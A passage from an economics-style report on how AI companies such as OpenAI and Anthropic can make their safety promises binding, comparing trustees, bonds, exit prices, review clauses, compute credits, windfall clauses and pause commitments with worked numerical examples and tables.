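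Choosing people from outside the field reduces this danger, but they may then depend on insiders to explain the technology. Anthropic's recent trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

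### When staff and suppliers own shares

Even a fully independent guardian has to deal with people who can cripple the firm. According to the Harvard chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against the wrong group. They limited the power of ordinary shareholders, because theorists of corporate purpose had mostly worried about what economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", in which profit-minded shareholders push a company away from its social aims. But they also paid employees and cloud suppliers in shares, and a firm can't quickly replace what those groups provide.

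Owning shares can give an employee a reason to favour a risky release. Suppose a release has a 90 per cent chance of raising the firm's value by half and a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. An employee with only a salary gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses her job if it fails, so she would prefer caution. If she also owns $4 million of shares, she has a 90 per cent chance of gaining $2 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $4 million. Her average gain is $1.4 million, which far outweighs the risk to her salary.

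The chapter calls groups such as engineers and cloud companies "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but engineers can leave together, and a cloud company can withhold the computing power a firm's models run on. The chapter suggests that OpenAI's directors may have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 because the directors had no shareholders to answer to.

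This explanation fits the events, but the evidence for it comes mostly from that one crisis, in which loyalty to Altman and the directors' poor communication also played a part. Anthropic's arrangements will provide another test. Its employees hold a great deal of stock, and they may be able to help the founders override the trust. Their votes come almost entirely from shares they have pledged to charity. This weakens the personal profit motive, but an employee who has pledged her shares to a cause she cares about still wants them to be worth more.

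The chapter was written about private companies, and Anthropic is now listed. Once any restrictions on sales end, its staff can sell shares gradually instead of depending on a single deal as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. That makes a sudden revolt over the loss of one deal less likely. It also means they can see the value of their shares change every day.

The chapter considers paying staff partly in shares that they receive only if the firm meets safety goals. Somebody would have to measure safety, and the board might set easy goals once its own commitment to safety had weakened, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. Such pay usually depends on about three years' results, while some dangers would take longer to appear. Another proposal is a loan that investors forgive if the firm keeps to its social purpose and that converts into shares if it doesn't. The firm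 could use the money to pay staff in cash. The main obstacle is finding enough lenders who would accept poor returns for the sake of safety, given how much the labs spend.

### Remedies, and how much evidence supports them

Assigning inspectors by lottery has the strongest evidence, since researchers have compared it with letting the inspected party choose in both Gujarat and Italy. It would work less well for AI firms at present, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many capable auditors. If four evaluators are suitable, a lab still has a one-in-four chance of drawing the one it would have picked. But a lottery would stop a lab from dropping an evaluator after a critical report, which may be the more important benefit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between labs and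 evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on.

Labs could also pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent on revenue would have raised more than $67 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, roughly what METR raised from donors in half a year. The Gujarat experiment included a central fund, but nobody has measured the fund's effect separately. For two decades, listed companies in America have paid fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and no single company can cut the board's budget.

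Government appointment makes an enforcer less dependent on the firm but more exposed to politics. The SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and can remove them, and in 2021, after a change of government, it dismissed the chairman. In the United States, where the president opposes binding rules for AI, a federal appointee might be no stricter than one chosen by a lab. Splitting appointments among several bodies, such as a university, a state attorney general and a scientific academy, would make it harder for any one of them to control the enforcer, but no AI firm has tried it.

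It is hard to stop firms from choosing who judges them, and credit rating agencies are an example. In 2010 the United States Senate voted to have a public board assign an agency to rate certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer shop around for a favorable rating. Congress replaced the plan with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

Fixed terms protect an enforcer if they are long and can't be renewed, because then nobody can use reappointment to reward or punish her. Judges on Germany's Constitutional Court serve a single term of twelve years, whereas Anthropic's terms last one year and are renewable. Changing the inspector often has a drawback, since newcomers know less. Italy requires listed companies to change auditors periodically, and Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*,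 found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. The Ben & Jerry's case is also a reason to prevent a firm from introducing a term limit once members are serving.

A right to publish dissent is easy to grant, and some evaluators already have it. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions, and the Oversight Board was able to tell the public that Facebook had left seven questions unanswered. Nobody seems to have tested whether this right makes firms behave better. The Board's complaint did not produce the missing answers, but it helped readers judge how far to trust the ruling. Anthropic's trustees could be given the same right, so that a trustee who lost a vote or failed to win another term could explain why.

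Tallarita doubts that any insulation is enough, because somebody still has to make the guardians do their job. He wants AI labs to disclose as much as listed companies do about matters such as ownership and major contracts, and to give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission. He quotes James Madison's maxim that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and admits that the right mechanism may not exist.

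American law provides such an incentive through the False Claims Act, which lets a private person who sues a company for defrauding the federal government keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. These rewards are often available in health care because the government is a large customer, but health care may differ in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

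An AI firm could promise something similar by contract. It could post a bond against releasing an untested model and offer part of it to the first person, inside or outside the company, who proved a breach to an independent judge. The share would have to be large enough to make up for a lost career and small enough not to attract baseless claims. The firm would also have to waive any confidentiality agreement that kept its employees from giving evidence.

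## How much flexibility does a binding promise cost?

A firm can post a large bond and reward people for exposing its breaches, then find that it promised the wrong thing. A restraint that stops managers from giving in to temptation can also stop them from responding sensibly to events nobody foresaw. Economists have studied this trade-off most closely in central banks, which influence prices and employment by controlling a country's money.

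### Rules against discretion

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government that always does what looks best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Suppose a central bank promises zero inflation, and workers and employers then agree on wages for the year. If the bank breaks its promise by creating more money, prices rise, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, and employers hire more people. But workers who expect this will ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Like the AI firm in the trust game, the bank suffers because other people can predict what it will do once they have relied on its word.

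A fixed rule removes the temptation, but it also stops the bank from helping in a recession. A small model can be used to compare these effects. Suppose society's loss each year is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between output and a target 2 per cent above its normal level. Each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1 per cent. After workers and employers agree on wages, a shock is equally likely to raise or lower output by 2 per cent.

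If people expect inflation of e and the shock lowers output by s, a bank with full discretion chooses the inflation rate π that minimises

π² + (π − e − s − 2)².

The bank sets inflation at π = (e + s + 2)/2, where e is expected inflation and s is the shock. Since the shocks average zero, people's expectations are right on average only if e = 2. So inflation averages 2 per cent, and the bank gains no output from it.

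| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Average loss, with shocks of 2 per cent | Average loss, with shocks of 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule of zero | 0% | 8 | 20 |
| A bank with full discretion | 2% | 10 | 16 |
| A banker who gives inflation double weight | 1% | 7.2 | 13.9 |

The rule beats discretion when shocks are smaller than about 2.8 per cent and loses to it when they are larger. The Federal Reserve economist Orphanides (1999) used more realistic assumptions and also found that, if discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is best only in some circumstances.

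The last row shows a compromise the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People expect less inflation from her, and she still offsets part of each shock. A firm does something similar when it gives the power to choose directors to trustees who care more about safety than its shareholders do, instead of trying to write a rule for every case.

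Rogoff's banker still responds too little to a very large shock. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) therefore lets the government dismiss the banker, but at a cost to itself. In an ordinary year dismissal isn't worth the cost, so the banker does as she likes. In an extreme year it would be worth the cost, so she gives way to keep her job. The government gets flexibility without having to dismiss her. Because the government is also tempted by inflation, the arrangement depends on dismissal costing it something.

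### An exit at a price

The same idea applies to a promise without a guardian. Suppose an AI firm has promised not to release a certain kind of model until a named laboratory has tested its safeguards. There is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's progress tempts the firm to release early. An early release would earn the firm 10 and cost other people 30. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory closes, in which case the promise would keep a harmless model off the market permanently and cost the firm 100.

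With full discretion, the firm breaks its promise whenever it gains by doing so, and the average loss to everyone combined is 0.3 × (30 − 10) = 6. A completely rigid promise prevents harm from an early release, but the firm loses 100 if the laboratory closes, so the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The rigid promise would be better than discretion only if the chance of the laboratory closing were below 6 per cent.

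Now suppose the firm can get out of the promise by paying 20. It won't pay 20 to gain 10, so it keeps the promise when tempted. It will pay 20 to avoid losing 100, so the average loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the 20 goes to a charity instead of being wasted, society loses nothing. Nobody has to judge whether the firm's reason for leaving is good, because the firm pays only when it has a lot at stake.

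The exit fails once the temptation is worth more than 20. Suppose an early release would now earn the firm 25 and cost other people 75.

| Arrangement | Average loss if early release earns 10 and costs others 30 | Average loss if it earns 25 and costs others 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 6 | 15 |
| Rigid promise | 10 | 10 |
| Exit costing 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Exit costing 30 | 3 | 3 |

With the larger temptation, an exit price of 20 is the worst arrangement, because the firm releases the model anyway and wastes the 20. Raising the price to 30 solves the problem at little extra cost. The price has to be higher than the largest temptation and lower than the cost of keeping the promise in a real emergency, which is 100 here. If breaking the promise might earn the firm more than 100, no price will stop it from breaking the promise for profit while still letting it break the promise in an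 emergency.

A price for breaking the promise also works only if keeping the promise hurts the firm itself. If doctors urgently needed the model to fight an epidemic, the delay would harm patients, and the firm might not pay 20 to help them.

### Argentina's currency board

*How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) argues that the high penalty for breaking a strong exchange-rate commitment is a key reason policymakers hold back from making one. In Argentina, inflation averaged more than 2,000 per cent in 1989 and 1990, and few people believed that the government would stop printing money. In 1991 Congress passed a law that fixed the currency to the US dollar, soon at one peso to one dollar, and required the central bank to hold enough foreign reserves to back the money it issued, an arrangement called a currency board. Only Congress could change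 the rate.

Argentina's promise to keep the peso fixed to the dollar worked at first, and by 1994 inflation was about 4 per cent. Argentines borrowed, saved and signed contracts in dollars. This made the promise more believable but also more damaging to break, because a fall in the peso would bankrupt people who earned pesos and owed dollars.

The peso then rose with the dollar, and in January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its own currency fall. Argentine exports became expensive, and the country was already in a recession that would last four years. The government could not devalue or print money to help, so it tried to defend the promise by making more. In August 2001 Congress declared bank deposits untouchable, but that December the government froze them to stop a run on the banks.

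Argentina's president resigned amid riots, the government defaulted on its debts, and in January 2002 Congress ended the fixed exchange rate. The peso lost more than two-thirds of its value within months, and the economy shrank by about 11 per cent that year. Economists still argue about how much of the damage came from the fixed rate and how much from public borrowing. But the law that fixed the rate contained no planned way out, so Argentina abandoned it in the middle of a crisis, much as leaders have sometimes discarded constitutions that were too hard to amend.

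A planned exit would have done the least economic damage in the mid-1990s, when the economy was growing and people trusted the peso, but that was also when the government had the least reason to want one. Similarly, a firm can negotiate the terms for leaving a safety promise most calmly when it writes the promise, before it has any wish to leave.

### Setting a minimum

A promise can also leave room for judgment by fixing only a minimum. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who will be tempted to spend too much but will also learn later how much she needs. If an outsider could verify her needs, she could write a contract that allowed the right amount of spending for each level of need, and so commit without losing any flexibility. In the model, only she can observe her needs.

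In their model, the woman's need on the day is θ, and she gives the future only a fraction β of its proper weight, so she spends as if her need were θ/β. If she gives the future half weight and her need is 1.5, she spends as if it were 3. Suppose no real need exceeds 2. Her earlier self then knows that anyone who spends as if her need were 3 is giving in to temptation, and can forbid that much spending without losing any useful flexibility. The resulting rule is that she must save at least a certain amount and may save more.

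The minimum should be stricter than this argument suggests. It should bind everyone whose need is above a cut-off c, chosen so that c/β equals the average need of the people above it. Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If β is 0.8, the cut-off is 4/3 and the minimum binds a third of people. If β is 0.5, the cut-off is 2/3 and it binds two-thirds of them. People who face stronger temptation, meaning a lower β, should therefore leave themselves less choice.

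A minimum on its own is the best commitment of this kind only if higher needs don't become rare too quickly. If F(θ) is the share of people whose need is at most θ, and f(θ) is the density of people at that need, then

(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

must not fall as θ rises to the cut-off. For a smooth distribution, this means that a 1 per cent rise in need can't reduce the density by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) per cent. The limit is 3 per cent when β is 0.5 and 11 per cent when β is 0.9, so the condition is easy to meet when temptation is mild. If it fails, the person can do better by also forbidding some choices above the minimum.

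The economists applied the same mathematics to people who ignore how their choices affect others, a case closer to an AI firm's situation. A firm might promise to spend at least a tenth of its computing power on safety research, or to test every new model for at least eight weeks, and leave its managers free to do more.

The model assumes that needs have an upper limit. Without one, if very large needs are common enough, it can be best to have no rule at all. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, also corrected two of the original results and showed that the best contract may include a penalty that destroys money, even for the person with the greatest need. Banks' charges for early withdrawal from fixed-term deposits are an example. In an earlier paper, Ambrus and Egorov noted that many savers pay these charges, often because they suddenly need cash. A minimum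 that savers can break by paying a penalty can therefore be better than one that nobody may break.

### Guardians who do too much

Trustees and foundation directors offer another kind of flexibility, because they can judge each case as it comes. Critics usually expect them to give in to investors and staff, and so to do too little. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that these guardians, whom they call "agents without principals", may also do too much. Investors can't remove them, and no firm can pay them according to how well they serve humanity, because nobody can measure that.

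In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence because they objected to sales in the West Bank. The decision brought lawsuits and boycotts against Unilever, which owned the company. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

Their second example is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which nearly wiped out the investors. Some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start rival firms. Fried and Reiter recommend that firms with guardians give investors a "kill switch", the power to remove the guardians by a large majority, which Anthropic's trust had when they wrote. They expect investors to use it only against unreasonable guardians, since using it when humanity was really in danger would invite public anger and government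 intervention. They also expect the threat alone to keep guardians reasonable, as it does with Lohmann's central banker.

The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter found only three firms that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit, and they don't claim that such guardians always fail. They leave out Patagonia, which has no outside investors, and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust needs its profits to run a school. The OpenAI case is a doubtful example of excessive zeal for safety, because the lawyers who investigated Sam Altman's dismissal concluded that concern about product safety had not caused it.

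In both cases, the guardians' mission suffered because other people could get around them. Unilever handed over Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, and OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. A kill switch might have saved the investors money, but it would not have helped either mission.

One objection to Fried and Reiter is that a rule does not restrain people who can override it when they are tempted to. They partly concede this, saying that the override makes guardians less able to protect society and more likely to do too little. How much protection remains depends on how much people lose by using the override. In Lohmann's model, the government suffers a loss when it dismisses its banker, but shareholders who vote out a trust face only effort and bad publicity.

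Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion wants to release a model that has a 99 per cent chance of adding $200 billion to its value and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the firm and costs other people $50 trillion. On average, the shareholders gain $188 billion and everyone else loses $500 billion. Shareholders who care only about money would remove a guardian who blocked the release, and they could sincerely call her unreasonable, since 99 times out of 100 the disaster would not have happened.

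Anthropic has since changed its structure, and its founders and staff now seem to hold the power to override its trust. Some of them would have made the decision the trustees were trying to stop.

A firm that fears overzealous trustees could instead let a large majority of shareholders ask a court or an independent panel to replace individual trustees. The trust itself would keep its powers, so the firm would still be bound by its promise.

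### Expiry dates, reviews and delays

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. It keeps a firm from being stuck with an outdated promise, but it also makes a good one easier to drop. In 1994 the United States Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. Managers who disliked a safety rule would likewise only have to block its renewal. A firm could instead tie the expiry to an event. For example, a promise to submit models to outside testing might end when a law requires equivalent tests.

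A review clause makes the firm reconsider the rule on a set date, but the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. This suits safety promises better, because a deadlocked board leaves the restraint in place. Reviews should be fairly frequent. If a promise has a 10 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently unsuitable, the chance that it is still suitable is 81 per cent after two years, 59 per cent after five and 35 per cent after ten. A firm can also require a public report before each review, in which managers explain what has changed since they made the promise.

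Delaying changes to a safety rule helps a firm resist temptations that don't last. If a change takes effect only after 90 days, managers have less reason to make it in response to a rival's release this month. Anthropic's board faced no such delay when it dropped the company's pledge to pause. A delay can be dangerous if the firm needs to act at once, for instance to fix a flaw that lets users bypass a model's safeguards. The firm can avoid this by delaying only changes that loosen a rule. Some changes both loosen and tighten a rule, such as replacing an old test with a better one that is easier to pass, so somebody outside the firm should decide whether the delay applies to each change.

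### Asking an outsider's permission

An outsider can also judge whether the firm has a good reason to break its promise. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes World Trade Organization rules that let a government set its tariffs freely below an agreed cap but exceed the cap only if someone verifies its circumstances. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) showed that a limit with this kind of escape clause is the best arrangement if checking is cheap enough. An AI firm could similarly let its managers exceed a safety minimum freely but require them to apply to an outside panel before going below it.

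The panel will make mistakes. In the example of the firm and the testing laboratory, suppose it refuses one in five genuine requests and grants one in ten of the others. The average loss from refusals is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, and the average loss from mistaken approvals is 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6. The total of 2.6 is slightly worse than with the exit costing 20, even before anyone pays the panel. But with the larger temptation, the average loss rises only to 3.5 with the panel, compared with 23 with the exit. A panel is therefore more useful when nobody can predict how large the temptation will be, as long as it doesn't become more lenient when the firm has more to gain.

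Permission to depart from a rule should normally be temporary. *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023) distinguishes break clauses, which end a contract early, from the escape clauses in trade agreements and fiscal rules, which typically allow a temporary departure in extreme circumstances. If the panel suspends a rule for three months, managers have to justify any further departure when the suspension ends. Deleting the rule would remove that check the next time they are tempted.

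Permission to break a binding promise should come from people who don't expect to need it themselves. In 2003 France and Germany were breaking the European Union's limit on government deficits, which is 3 per cent of national income. The finance ministers of the member states, including those of the two offenders, had to decide whether to move towards penalties, and they suspended the procedure. Halac and Yared point out that fiscal rules can't spell out what to do after every shock, so some discretion may be best, but here it belonged partly to the governments that wanted to use it. A panel drawn from rival AI labs would have a similar reason to be lenient, because each lab might want the same favour later.

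## Which restraint suits which promise by an AI firm?

A firm that promises its safety team a fifth of its computing power needs a different restraint from one that promises to stop training a dangerous model. The choice depends partly on whether an outsider could verify a breach and how likely it is that circumstances will make keeping the promise a mistake.

The choice of restraint depends partly on verification, because a penalty deters a firm only if the firm expects someone to prove the breach. It also depends on circumstances, since a tight restraint makes a mistaken promise more damaging, as Argentina found with its fixed exchange rate.

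| | The promise will probably stay sensible | Circumstances may well make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **An outsider can verify a breach** | Hand over the asset now, or post a bond with few exits | A bond or charter clause with a priced exit, or a panel that can suspend it |
| **An outsider can't verify a breach** | Let inspectors in, then post a bond | Independent people, such as trustees, who judge each case |

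If a firm promises everyone free use of a safety tool, an irrevocable licence is enough, because users can tell whether they still have free use and sharing the tool is unlikely to become a mistake. A promise not to release a model until a named laboratory has tested it is just as easy to check, but the laboratory might close, so the firm needs a way to be released from it. A promise not to train on customers' conversations will probably stay sensible, but customers can't see the training data, so the firm would have to admit an inspector.

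Some promises are too vague to enforce with penalties. Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, but the motto was not legally binding, and a judge could hardly have ruled on whether Google had broken it. Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh the public benefit, but experts say its filing gives it wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. A firm can back promises like these only by choosing good people to interpret them.

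Any restraint a firm chooses has to survive a change in the firm's leaders or in what they want. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem.

### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

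*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its compute came from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed quarterly, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources were anonymous, but Leike also complained publicly about compute when he left. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

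Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI owed 5 per cent a year, it was well behind by May 2024. If it could leave most of the compute until the end, it has until July 2027.

OpenAI also told US senators in 2024 that it had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But it described the goal as aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "safety", a term that could cover almost any testing of a new product.

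OpenAI could have avoided most of this by defining the quantity. Suppose it had secured 800 million chip-hours by July 2023. A fifth of that is 160 million, or 10 million a quarter for 16 quarters. The promise would specify a type of chip and a conversion rate for other types, so that managers couldn't fill the quota with old hardware. An auditor would check the usage logs and publish the total every quarter. Three reports would have come out by May 2024, exposing the shortfall while Sutskever and Leike still worked there.

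An audit would expose a shortfall in compute but not correct it. OpenAI could instead have paid for the compute in advance and given the credits to an independent holder, such as a university. The holder would release 10 million chip-hours to the team each quarter without asking OpenAI's managers. Any hours left at the end of the quarter would go to safety researchers outside the company.

The forfeit is the loss of those hours. It can be small because managers could never use the hours for products, so they would gain almost nothing by obstructing the team. The trigger is the end of the quarter, and the auditor is the judge.

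The firm would also need a way to change its research plans. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. They may have been right, so the holder could let OpenAI move computing hours to another team working on the same problem, but not to products. The promise is otherwise unlikely to become a mistake, because it covers a fifth of a fixed stock of compute. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, that fifth would be only 2 per cent of the total.

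Paying in advance can waste money. Suppose a firm needs four equal batches of compute, one now and one in each of the next three years, and the price falls 30 per cent a year. If each batch costs 1 today, buying all four now costs 4, while buying each when it is needed costs 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343, or about 2.5. The firm could instead deposit money and let the holder buy chip-hours as they are needed, at the price at that time.

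This design is weakest where the holder has to decide what counts as research on superintelligence, because managers will want to include work they would have done anyway. Credits also do not stop managers from leaving the team with plenty of compute but too few researchers, or from denying it access to the newest models.

### A promise to share profits

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a firm keeps a promise to share wealth, because accountants already audit profits and share registers record who owns a company. Giving money away also seldom turns out to be a mistake, provided the amount depends on how well the firm does.

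In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI firm promises to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits it later earns. They defined "extraordinarily large" relative to world economic output, so the threshold would rise as the economy grew.

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year. A firm agrees to donate 1 per cent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of that output, and 20 per cent of any profits above that. If its profits were $100 billion, it would owe nothing. If they were $2 trillion, it would owe 1 per cent of $1.08 trillion plus 20 per cent of $800 billion, or about $171 billion.

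A firm can accept these terms cheaply while such profits are unlikely. If its managers see a 1 per cent chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, the clause's expected cost for that year is about $1.7 billion. OpenAI's profit cap was also cheap to accept early on, and the company removed it before it took effect. A contract with a large charity would be harder to cancel, because the charity would have strong reason to refuse. A court could also enforce it well, since ordering the firm to pay would give the charity exactly what it was promised.

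No AI firm is known to have signed a windfall clause. A firm that did would need to receive something in return, because American courts don't usually enforce a promise to make a gift, though many make exceptions for pledges to charity. The definition of profit is the clause's weakest point. Managers could spend the money on more chips before it counted as profit, or move the business to a company that hadn't signed.

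Anthropic and its founders have promised shares. The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth covers roughly 7 per cent of the company. That stake was worth about $144 billion at the company's $2 trillion valuation on its first day of trading.

In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would receive 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by 50 per cent above a baseline not yet disclosed. Together with other pledges, this would dedicate about 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

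Little of this is binding:

| Part of the promise | What makes it binding |
|---|---|
| The founders' 80 per cent | Nothing, until a founder transfers the shares or signs an agreement that a charity can enforce |
| The fund's first 5 per cent | Stockholder approval and the transfer of the shares, though Anthropic would still own the fund |
| Each further 2 per cent | Nothing, because the board decides |
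| Payments from the fund | Nothing in the announced terms sets a minimum |

The fund would be a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. American private foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their endowment's value, but LLCs have no such minimum and disclose less, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, called the announcement more an intention than an act. An LLC can, however, pay individuals directly in ways a charity can't, which would help if AI put many people out of work. But a parent company can normally rewrite or dissolve a subsidiary it owns, so the fund resembles a coal company's self-bond.

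It is also unclear whether each further step of 50 per cent is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If Anthropic's value quadrupled from the baseline, it would have risen by six steps on the first reading but three on the second, so the fund could end up with either 17 or 11 per cent of the shares. Anthropic has said it will publish the thresholds.

Anthropic could make the promise much firmer by giving non-voting shares to an independent charity. The trigger for each further 2 per cent would be the 90-day average share price, which is public and which an accounting firm would certify. If the company didn't deliver the shares, the charity could sue for them or their value, plus a penalty of, say, 10 per cent.

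A promise by Anthropic to give shares to a charity would not need an escape clause for bad years, since handing over shares uses no cash and the gift loses value when the company does. Because nobody knows yet whom AI will harm, the charity's board should be able to change the recipients, but not return the shares. The weakest points would be the board's independence and the company's ability to dilute the charity's stake by issuing new shares.

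The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so its part of the wealth doesn't depend on a later decision to give.

### A promise to pause

It is hard to bind a firm to a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed the threshold and the firm will probably have to revise the threshold as it learns more.

People may disagree about whether a promise was broken even when every version of it is public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not defined the next safety level, ASL-4, despite its 2023 promise to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that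 the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests, and that these were missing.

Secrecy makes verification harder still. Patell and Guest point out that to be sure a developer has no dangerous AI, a verifier must establish that the systems she knows about are safe and that there are no others. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power. She must also check that nobody has altered a model since its test, because anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

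A firm can make part of the promise verifiable by tying it to an event that outsiders can see, as it would for an escrow. For example, it can promise not to release any model above a certain size until an outside panel has published its consent. It can make the same promise about starting a larger training run, and a cloud provider's records could help confirm that it complied.

The panel of trustees and independent evaluators would judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. If a test stopped working, as Anthropic's quick biology tests did, the panel could replace it without ending the promise.

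The forfeit should depend on how easily a breach can be proved. Suppose again that breaking the promise would earn the firm $2 billion and exposure would cost it $1 billion in lost business. If there is a 90 per cent chance that someone will prove an early release, a bond of about $1.2 billion deters it. If the chance of proving that the firm secretly used a dangerous model in its own research is only 20 per cent, the bond has to be $9 billion. The firm should therefore use a bond to back its rule on releases, and set it as a multiple of revenue so that it grows with the gain from breaking the promise. For internal use, it would have to rely on inspectors and on trustees who can have the chief executive dismissed.

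The panel could suspend the promise for up to 90 days at a time. The firm might ask for a suspension if a careless rival were about to release a comparable model. Anthropic's current policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic itself.

Several firms could reduce the need for exceptions by signing a contract that took effect only when all the leading developers had joined. Each would then know that it wouldn't lose customers to the others by pausing. They would probably need approval from competition authorities, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel.

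Restraints are weakest for research inside the company, where evaluators depend on what the firm lets them see and the temptation to break a promise may be strongest. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. If he is right, pausing that research would cost the company far more than delaying a release. No single device is strong enough for this case. Patell and Guest reach a similar view about governments and suggest combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone.

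### The devices compared

"None found" in the last column means that no AI firm is known to use the device to back a promise of this kind.

| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | What outsiders must be able to verify | Price of breach | Flexibility lost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The firm's reputation | Management or the board | Changes to the text | Bad publicity | Very little | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
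| Notice period | The timing of a change | The parties that agreed it | The date of the notice | A lawsuit | Speed in an emergency | OpenAI's 21 days' notice to California |
| Charter clause | The acts it names | The board and shareholders, sometimes by a larger majority | Whether the firm did the named act | A court order | Much, for the named acts | OpenAI's mission clause |
| Shares that elect directors | Who runs the firm | The holder, and at Anthropic perhaps the founders and staff | Who fills the board seats | Dismissal of managers | Little, since directors judge each case | Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation |
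| Contract with an evaluator | Access and publication | The two parties together | Whether the evaluator could publish freely | Damages or a public complaint | Little | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
| Bond | Any act that a judge can confirm | Whoever may waive the claim | The breach | The sum pledged | Little, if the firm can afford to pay and leave | None found |
| Escrow | The deposited asset | The parties, if the terms allow | The condition for release | The asset | Use of the asset in the meantime | None found |
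| Prepaid compute credits | Chip-hours for a stated use | The holder | Usage logs | Unused hours go to outsiders | Use of those hours for products | None found |
| Windfall clause | Part of any enormous profits | The charity that signed it | Audited profits | A debt that a court can enforce | Little, until profits are enormous | None found |
| Pledge of shares | The donor's reputation | The donor | What the donor has given | Embarrassment | Very little | The Anthropic founders' 80 per cent |
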